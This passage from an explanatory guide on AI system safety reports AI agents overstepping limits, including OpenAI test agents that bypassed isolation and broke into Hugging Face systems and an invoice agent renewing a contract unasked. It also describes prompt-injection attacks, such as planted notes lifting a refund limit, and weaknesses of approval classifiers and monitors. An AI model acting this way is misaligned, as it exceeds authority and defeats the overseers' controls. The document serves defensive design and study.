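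The other reply is to accept that some inputs will fall outside the operating conditions and to catch them in use. This requires a detector and a fallback, which is what the system does when the component leaves those conditions. Under SAE International's standard, a Level 3 car prompts a person to take over, while a Level 4 car must be able to come to a stable stop by itself, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Because the kernel method's score falls gradually as a state moves away from the data, a monitor could also warn the operator before the car or aircraft reaches the limit of its operating conditions.

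The refund shop can easily fall back on sending the request to a reviewer. But detectors also reject valid cases, and the reviewers have time for only a limited number of these. Suppose a detector catches all 600 furniture requests and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 8,900. The reviewers would receive 600 + 890 = 1,490 extra requests a month, and after the large claims they have time for 1,500. If the detector wrongly rejected 5%, they would receive 1,045 and have some time left to check the assistant's other decisions. The shop hardly needs a learned detector here, since its order records already show whether an item is furniture.

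### When a customer asks for legal advice

Order records are less useful for describing what customers write. A customer using the refund assistant can type anything into the message box, so the possible messages can't be described by a list or a range, as road types and heights can.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts the operational design domain to AI systems in general. Khlaaf reasons that nobody can assess the risks of a general model for every task it might perform, so each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf describes each use in five categories. Assessors go through the combinations of these categories and record each hazard they find, with its severity and likelihood.

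One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier used on skin darker than that in its training images. The hazard involves health (the application), race (a protected characteristic) and the training data (the vector, or the point where harm enters the system).

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "My jacket never came, but the courier says it did. Does the law entitle me to a refund, and should I sue?" The table compares an ordinary refund request with this legal question, assuming the assistant writes a reply.

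| Khlaaf's category | Refund request | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Manufacturing and commerce | Law |
| Users and agents | Customer and reviewers | Customer, who may rely on the answer in a dispute with the shop |
| Vector | Message, order record, payment software | Message and written reply |
| Protected characteristics | Language: a clumsy message may look like a false claim | Language: the customer may misread a legal term |
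| Assets | The shop's money and order data | The customer's claim and the shop's legal position |

Law and commerce are separate domains on Khlaaf's list, so the shop cannot rely on its assessment of refunds and would need another before the assistant gave legal advice. Such advice would also create a conflict of interest, since the shop's own assistant would be advising a customer on whether to sue the shop.

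Khlaaf's categories do not specify how the software should handle a message that contains a valid refund request and a legal question in adjoining sentences. A single sentence can also belong to both domains. "You can return it within 30 days" states a shop rule, but a customer may read it as describing their legal rights. The categories are more useful to people assessing a use before release than to a detector that has to sort messages one at a time.

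The narrow role statement already prevents the worst outcome, which is the component giving legal advice, because it can return only "approve" or "refuse". It can still do harm by approving a doubtful claim because of the threat to sue, or by refusing a sound one and leaving the legal question unanswered. Neither output is right, so the component needs a third, "refer", which sends the request to a reviewer. The shop could then write its operating conditions like this:

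> The component decides refund requests for clothing and household goods, other than furniture, that the shop sold within the past 12 months. The request must be in English and come from the customer who placed the order. Requests about furniture or gifts go to a reviewer, as do messages in other languages. The component returns "refer" if a message threatens legal action or asks for anything besides a refund, including legal advice.

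Ordinary code can check the product, the date and the customer's account, and simple software can usually identify the language. Only the model can apply the last sentence, and it will sometimes miss a legal question. The shop should collect messages like the one about the jacket and measure how often the component refers them.

### When the purpose or the model changes

Products tend to gain new uses after release. Once customers trust the refund assistant, someone at the shop will suggest that it also answer product questions, then recommend repairs, then decide who may pay in instalments. Each step looks like a small change from the last, but the shop still has evidence only about refunds for clothing and household goods.

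The EU's AI Act attaches legal consequences to some of these steps. If the shop bought the assistant from a supplier, the supplier is the provider and the shop is the deployer, which has lighter duties. With instalment plans, the assistant would judge whether people are creditworthy, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and having the system's conformity assessed. The original supplier must hand over the information this requires, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

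If the assistant started giving customers legal advice, Article 25 would probably not apply, because the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assists courts or helps settle disputes, not AI that advises shoppers. Khlaaf's scheme would still require a new assessment, so a shop that reassessed only when the law required it would miss a change that its own risk assessors should have caught.

A model can also change while its purpose stays the same. In the US, makers of medical software often need fresh approval for a significant update, but the law lets them get planned changes approved in advance. The maker describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan as part of its original application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them together with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing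 them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a company makes software that detects diabetic eye disease and has approval for four types of camera. Its plan allows it to add a fifth. The protocol requires it to collect 2,000 photographs from the new camera at three or more clinics, have eye specialists grade them, keep 1,000 for testing and retrain the model with the rest. The new version must find at least 87% of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy ones, both on the new camera and on the old four. The company retests the old cameras because retraining for one camera can harm results on the others, a risk described in the plan's risk assessment.

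On the first attempt, the software finds 91% of diseased eyes with the new camera but only 85% with the old ones. The maker is not allowed to release it, even though the new camera works well. It adds more of the older photographs to the training data, retrains the software, and tests it on previously unused photographs. This time the software finds 89% with the new camera and 90% with the old ones, and clears more than 90% of healthy eyes on both sets. The maker can release the update and add the fifth camera to the instructions without a new application. The plan would not cover detecting glaucoma as well, because that is a different intended use.

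Similarly, under the AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original conformity assessment.

The shop could use such a plan for furniture, though no regulator asks it for one. For a month, reviewers would decide all 600 furniture claims while the component processed the same claims without its decisions taking effect. If the component disagreed with the reviewers on no more than 12 claims, or 2%, the shop could change the operating conditions to include furniture. If it disagreed on 60, as the April figures suggest it might, furniture would stay with the reviewers.

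The plan works only for changes that the shop knows about. Suppliers' model upgrades have broken working products, and if a supplier replaces the assistant's model overnight, the shop has no time for a trial month. The shop needs a contract that keeps the model version fixed or requires the supplier to give enough notice for the shop to repeat its tests.

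## Enforced limits and instructions

A shop's refund assistant may pay up to $200 without review. The shop can write "never approve a refund above $200" in the prompt, but this is an instruction, which works only if the model follows it. If the shop instead programs the payment software to reject any larger amount, that is an enforced limit, which holds whatever the model outputs.

Models follow clear instructions most of the time, but nothing compels them to. The shop's prompt, the order record and the customer's message reach the model as a single sequence of text. If a message contains what looks like a note from the head of customer service lifting the limit, the model can judge it only by its wording. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, argues that a model cannot verify such a claim from the text that carries it, so any check that has to hold must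 be outside the model. Models can also overstep when nobody is trying to trick them. OpenAI says that agents it was testing in July 2026 bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* adds that the agents had several times questioned whether they were authorised to act as they did.

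Leong also tested an enforced limit, a program that checks each file deletion against a signed permission before carrying it out. The program allowed no deletions outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials. In 750 of these, it rejected a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record before any model was involved. Another 83 deletion attempts were aimed outside the scope, including 34 that used a link leading elsewhere, which a check of the written file path alone would have allowed. Leong presents this as a test that the program works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

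Instructions are still worth writing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, distinguishes instructions, which guide behaviour, from independent controls, which contain it. If the shop relied on the payment software alone, the model might keep approving $240 refunds that the software then rejected, and the customers would get nothing.

The guide also advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For refunds, that means the payment software, because every payment passes through it. A check in the code that reads customers' requests would miss a refund that reached the payment software by some other route.

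### Access, isolation and caps

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one resource. When a customer asks for a refund on order 1182, the shop's server could issue a ten-minute key that permits only reading that order and creating one refund on it. The database would then reject any request from the model for another customer's order.

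The key's scope has to match the task. Staff must be able to cancel the key as well as stop the assistant, because stopping the assistant does not cancel a key that another service already holds. Access can also widen without the shop changing anything. For example, a connection to the courier's website that could previously only read information may be able to change deliveries after the courier updates its software. The shop should block the new function until someone has reviewed it.

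A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. Like other enforced limits, it doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it does have to be built properly. It must cover every way out, including the ones the work needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where private data can leave in an ordinary-looking message. OpenAI's agents were also in a sandbox when they reached Hugging Face.

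Spending and rate caps limit how much a component can do in a given time. They must count everything they cover. For example, if the payment software added up all refunds on the same order before paying, customers could no longer split a large claim to get past the $200 rule. The software must also count payments that are still in progress. If the assistant has already paid $19,900 under a daily cap of $20,000 and two refunds of $100 arrive at the same moment, each may pass a check against the $19,900 total, and the shop pays $20,100.

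### Validators, filters and run-time monitors

An enforced limit can also check the model's output. Samani and Atkeson sort such mechanisms by when they act. A validator checks a plan or code before the system uses it, a filter changes an action during execution, and a run-time monitor watches the operation and hands control to a fallback when a violation is near.

A validator has to be right every time it approves something. In the blocks study, only 40 of GPT-4's first 100 plans were valid. A conventional program checked each plan against the task's rules and returned the invalid ones for revision, which raised the number of valid plans to 88. A robot that acted only on approved plans would have carried out those 88 and none of the 12 invalid ones, however often GPT-4 was wrong. But a validator protects only the property it encodes, so a program that checks whether a refund exceeds the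 purchase price cannot detect that the kettle was cracked.

A filter must have an accurate model of what the system can physically do. Suppose a language model tells a warehouse robot to move at 2 metres a second towards a wall 1 metre away. If the robot can brake at a metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance d is

v = √(2ad)

With a = 1 and d = 1, the limit is about 1.4 metres a second, so the filter lowers the command to that speed. On a wet floor, the robot might brake only half as hard. It would then need 2 metres to stop and would hit the wall even though the filter worked as designed.

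Filters that reduce a value to a set limit suit speeds and forces better than refunds. If the payment software cut a $240 approval to $200, a customer with a valid claim would be $40 short and might never learn why. It is safer for the software to reject the payment and send the request to a reviewer.

The classic design for run-time monitors is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple controller that can manage dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It works for those controllers and for neural networks because nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller. *Assuring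 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as constraining the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one such fallback in Auto GCAS, a system used on aircraft to keep them from hitting the ground. Its safe controller is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

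The difficult part, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), is the switching logic, which must separate safe states from unsafe ones. Switching when the aircraft is already in danger is too late. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second and loses 400 metres during the recovery manoeuvre. The monitor checks the height every half second, and the switch takes another half second. In the worst case the aircraft passes the threshold just after a check and drops 100 metres before the manoeuvre starts. The threshold must therefore be at least

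400 + 100 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 500 metres

At 450 metres, the monitor would detect the danger, but the aircraft could still crash. Using 1,500 metres instead would keep the aircraft safe, but the monitor would take over during ordinary low flying.

Simplex also needs a trusted fallback controller, which can be hard to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. Another limitation of the traditional design is that the fallback keeps control permanently after the switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They add a way to return control to the neural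 controller and to retrain it after a failure.

The shop could apply the same idea with a monitor that counts approvals per hour and, if the count jumps, holds all payments and sends requests to the reviewers. This fallback would be safe but slow. About 317 small requests arrive on an average day, and the reviewers have time for only 50 of them after handling the large claims, so the queue would grow by about 267 a day. The shop should decide beforehand who may switch the assistant back on, because pressure to restart it will build quickly.

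### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Text from outside the shop can contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers can train the model to resist such text or filter the text first, but those defences rely on learned behaviour and offer no guarantee. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model can be fooled. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that partly achieve this, each of which makes the agent less general.

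| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
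| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the value that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which calls the tools and any models that read outside text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

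The refund assistant is close to an action selector, because it can return only "approve", "refuse" or "refer". An instruction planted in a customer's message can turn a refusal into an approval for refunds of up to $200, but it cannot make the assistant pay a different card or open another customer's order.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case, a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. One version accepts only messages that resemble requests on an approved list, so it blocks honest customers whose requests the developers didn't think of. A looser version uses a classifier to reject messages that aren't about furniture. It turns away fewer customers, but someone can get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a question about sofas.

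CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-writing designs. Suppose the shop replaced its workflow with an agent, and an employee typed "Refund order 1182 if the courier lost the parcel." A planning model would receive that request and a description of the tools, but not the courier's web page. It would write a short program to fetch the page, check whether the parcel is lost and, if so, refund the purchase price to the original card. An ordinary program, the interpreter, would run it. The interpreter would give the page to a second model that has no tools and store the answer with a label recording where it came from. Before each tool call, it would check the labels against the shop's policies, one of which might require the card number to come from the order database.

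The labels are needed because fixing the order of steps does not protect the data that passes through them, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Without a policy on card numbers, a correct plan to pay a refund could still pay the wrong person. Some attacks still work even with the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that under a fixed plan an injection cannot add an action but can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. For example, a false line on the courier's page could lead the shop to refund a parcel that had arrived. The paper also finds that labels need to follow the program's choices as well as its data, because someone who sees which branch the program took may be able to infer the private value that decided it.

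The protection also doesn't extend automatically from one agent to several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a lead agent delegates work to other agents, which treat its messages as trusted requests. If a message includes text from a database that an outsider can edit, the receiving agent treats that text as part of its instructions, and the attack succeeds even though every agent runs CaMeL correctly. The paper's remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures is weak evidence of how often this weakness would matter in practice, but it does show that securing each agent is not enough.

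### The cost in completed tasks

Published figures for how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, while keeping performance comparable. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks. The second figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a team presenting a rival design. The model probably matters too, since the planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models and found that the performance loss from their extended version tended to shrink as the models improved, and was modest for the strongest.

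The loss in completed tasks is larger when the plan has to anticipate more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it must write branches in advance for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected system completed 31 (28.4%) in a single attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts. A deployed product would reach the higher figure only if it could identify the successful attempt, which it might not be able to do. The protected system also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text by which suppliers usually charge.

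Models and designs have both changed since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these percentages will soon be out of date. Other designs cause smaller losses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use for a different enforcement layer, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

How a system divides work among agents also affects the burden of enforcing limits. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed systems that label information and restrict where it may go. Using more agents kept restrictive labels from spreading as far, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Going from five to ten agents that all communicate with one another raises the number of connections from 10 to 45.

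The refund workflow loses little under CaMeL because its programmers have already fixed the steps. An agent that investigates complaints would lose more, because it would benefit more from being able to change its plan after reading a page.

### Capping the refund assistant's losses

Suppose the payment software limits the assistant to $200 a refund and $20,000 a day. Then

loss through refunds ≤ $20,000 × days until detection

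where detection means that someone notices the problem and stops the payments. The model's error rate does not appear in this formula. If the supplier replaced the model overnight and the new one approved every claim, the measured 2% would no longer apply, but the shop could still lose no more than $60,000 in three days. It can rely on that figure without testing the new model at all.

The $200 limit alone gives a weaker guarantee. On an average day, 317 refunds of $200 would come to about $63,000, and many false claims could make the total much higher.

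Time to detection matters as much as the cap. If nobody notices until the accounts close after 30 days, the bound is $600,000. Cutting detection time from three days to one reduces the worst case as much as lowering the cap to about $6,700 would, and it blocks no honest refunds.

A shop that caps its AI assistant's payments to customers at $20,000 a day limits its daily loss to that amount only if the assistant has no other way to pay and cannot raise the cap itself. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, the assistant could pay $20,000 at 11.50 pm and another $20,000 twenty minutes later. The actual loss would usually be lower than the cap, because some of the money would go to customers with valid claims.

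### Harms that no cap measures

An assistant that refused every refund request would never reach the cap. Customers would bear the loss, while the shop's refund total would look unusually good.

A misleading answer causes the same problem. Suppose the shop lets the assistant write replies, and it tells 300 customers that they can't return sale items when the shop's rules allow it. Each reply is a permitted action and involves no payment, so the payment software has nothing to reject. A daily message limit would reduce the number of people misled, but it would block correct replies just as readily.

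The same problem arises when an action is within the limits but wrong for the purpose. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. Leong observed this problem in 31 of 42 trials, where an agent with a valid permission caused deletions inside the permitted scope, so the checking program had no grounds to stop them.

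Sometimes a designer can narrow what the component may produce so that software can prevent such a harm. The shop could write 40 approved replies and let the model choose among them. The assistant could no longer invent a returns policy, though it could pick the wrong reply, and customers with unusual questions would get worse answers. The invoice agent's employer could require a person to approve any payment that renews a contract. A second model could check each reply or action before it takes effect, but that model can make mistakes too.

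Where no reliable mechanism exists, a system can still bound how often it goes wrong. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores the possible next actions. KnowNo uses example instructions with known answers to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If one action passes, the robot takes it; if several do, it asks the user. The shop could do the same with "approve" and "refuse", and send a request to a reviewer when both pass. Unlike a payment cap, this guarantee depends on new requests resembling the examples, and it allows some errors by design.

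### A limit that staff work around

A tighter limit lowers the worst case only while people keep using the system it protects. Suppose an assistant normally pays $12,000 a day in refunds, and in January refunds double to $24,000. The assistant reaches its $20,000 cap in the afternoon and leaves the remaining customers waiting. As complaints pile up, a supervisor starts issuing refunds through an administrator's account that has no cap, then shares the password with colleagues. By February someone has connected the assistant to that account to clear the backlog, so the limit still in the payment software no longer bounds the loss.

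Something similar happens with programming assistants. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention. Some set up blanket permissions for convenience, and others turn off every prompt. Claude Code's sandbox is safer, but each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's guide likewise warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools.

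The shop could instead plan for January by raising the cap to $30,000 for that month and setting a date for the software to restore the old cap. It would then have to detect a fault within two days rather than three to keep the worst case at $60,000. When the software blocks a refund, it should show staff which limit applied and who can grant an exception. A supervisor who can get a proper exception within an hour has less reason to share the administrator's password.

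## Supervision: who can notice and step in

The payment cap limits how much the refund assistant can lose in a day, but somebody has to review the assistant's decisions to find out whether it is refusing honest customers. Supervision means watching a component while having the means and the time to stop or correct it. It takes four main forms, which differ in when the supervisor gets involved.

| Form | What the supervisor does | In the shop |
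|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects every action before it takes effect | A reviewer confirms each refund before the software pays it |
| Approving a plan | Agrees once to a list of steps, which the component then carries out | A reviewer agrees that an agent may check with the courier and then pay |
| Watching with power to interrupt | Follows the work as it happens and stops it if something looks wrong | A manager watches the number of approvals per hour and can halt payments |
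| Auditing afterwards | Examines finished work and corrects what is still correctable | A reviewer rereads a sample of last week's decisions |

A person who must approve an action or a whole plan can step in before it causes harm. A manager who monitors how many refunds the assistant approves can stop a run of false refunds but is unlikely to stop the first, because the shop pays as soon as the assistant approves. An auditor reviewing the decisions later can usually correct only the refunds that were wrongly refused.

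Approving every action takes the reviewer the most time. Approving a plan takes less, but the reviewer approves it before seeing the data that its steps will use, such as the courier's page.

### What a supervisor needs

Whatever form supervision takes, the supervisor has to see the relevant facts, understand them, have the time and authority to act, and still be paying attention.

A request for approval may leave out a fact the user needs to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming assistants. A user asks an assistant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, and it proposes the usual command, "make clean && make". What this command deletes depends on another file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it also removes the source code and the project's history. The request looks the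 same both times, so the user can't tell what will be deleted without opening the other file.

Supervisors can also misjudge facts they can see. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* describes radiologists who worked with an AI tool called CheXpert. They often overrode its confident predictions, and often abandoned their own better predictions when it was uncertain. The tool offered little transparency, so they could not tell when to trust it. In a user study covered in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, about 90% of participants gave a simulated assistant data it did not need in at least some scenarios. They often did so because the data seemed harmless or they assumed the task required it.

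Reviewers need enough time to check each request. If the shop told its two reviewers to approve all 10,000 requests, each request would get a fifth of the time they now spend on one. Reviewers also need authority, because one who can report a fault but not stop payments has to find a manager while the assistant keeps paying. Auditors need records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

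Attention may be the hardest condition to maintain. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automated operators' work because they thought operators were unreliable, then left them to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. Vigilance research had already found that even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely run a process also lose the skill to run it, yet they must take over when something unusual has gone wrong. In Anthropic's survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers (2025), some had a similar worry about their skills fading.

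Bainbridge's problem gets worse as the automation improves. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer confirming the refund assistant's decisions would see 49 correct ones for every wrong one.

### Supervision as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions requirements for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before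 anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Article 14 would apply to the refund assistant only if the shop also let it decide who may pay in instalments.

Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may supervise and no minimum share of errors that a supervisor should catch. Knowing about automation bias also does little to counter it, since a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still have only a few seconds per case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering the bias between providers and deployers. A supplier could put a warning on the screen that the shop's reviewers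 use, but only the shop could give them fewer cases.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the supervising the policies require. He argues that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable while shifting blame onto the supervisor. Green would have an agency show that its proposed form of oversight works in practice before it adopts an algorithm. Few companies have published evidence that would meet this demanding standard.

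### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has published some for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, not the user, decides whether a command may run. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

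The classifier is a language model. It reads the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations so that they cannot persuade it to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

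Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the one dangerous command they were shown. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue might explain only part of the drop.

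The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and both let 110 through. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. People might read more carefully if they saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful, but the study did not test that.

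In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and rejected 39% of its plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody planted dangerous steps to test whether users would notice them.

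The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while making it the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file and may have been less careful than owners would be, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for a classifier to catch than one that is dangerous only in context.

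Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, so for many users the alternative to the classifier is no check at all, and the classifier is clearly an improvement for them. It may not be better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

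### How the classifier does on other dangers

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment on people. Several teams have tested the classifier, and its results depend heavily on the kind of danger.

In an evaluation that Anthropic published in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. For example, Claude might overwrite shared history after a user asked it to tidy up a proposed code change. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked a newer version of the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

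*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what it was authorised to do. The study found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not monitor some file edits.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval step. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the assistant, so the 62.7% figure does not measure the rate for Anthropic's customers. The result still shows that an approver can do little when the danger is missing from the text it reads.

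Wu and colleagues also built an approver that checks each command's effects. Their system first runs the command in an isolated environment and records which files it changes, which protected data it reads and where it tries to connect. A language model compares those effects with the user's request, and if it blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% of the tasks. Making an approver stricter instead would have mostly added false alarms, because the same model without the record of effects had already blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same commands. With the record, it blocked only 1.0%.

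This approach works only for effects that the system can contain and undo, so sending an email or making a bank payment would need different treatment. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the approver and tried to hide from it.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval will not produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and wants more independent confirmation that the classifier resists prompt injection. He imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the assistant to fetch some files before running the tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. He prefers to keep such data and tools out of the assistant's reach, an enforced limit that does not depend on anyone noticing the attack.

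### Letting it run and stepping in

People who stop approving every action may still be watching. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, the company examined how supervision of Claude Code changes as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of the assistant's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

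Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring and intervening, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so newcomers began with it whether or not they preferred it. The Decoder reads the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

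Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons Anthropic lists. A high interruption rate shows that users are following the work, but it is poor evidence that they would stop a harmful step in time.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, found similarly active users. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. After roughly 46% of prompts, they let it finish and then pushed back. Much of the correction therefore came after the work, as in an audit.

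The two studies differ on how often the assistant asks for help. Anthropic found that as tasks became more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, the assistant asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The samples differ, so both results may be right, but a shop would be unwise to rely on its assistant to ask whenever it is unsure.

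Programming also suits supervision by watching and interrupting, because a programmer can test code and usually undo a change before releasing it. A refund leaves the shop within seconds, so the manager can interrupt mainly to stop a fault that repeats, such as a sudden run of approvals.

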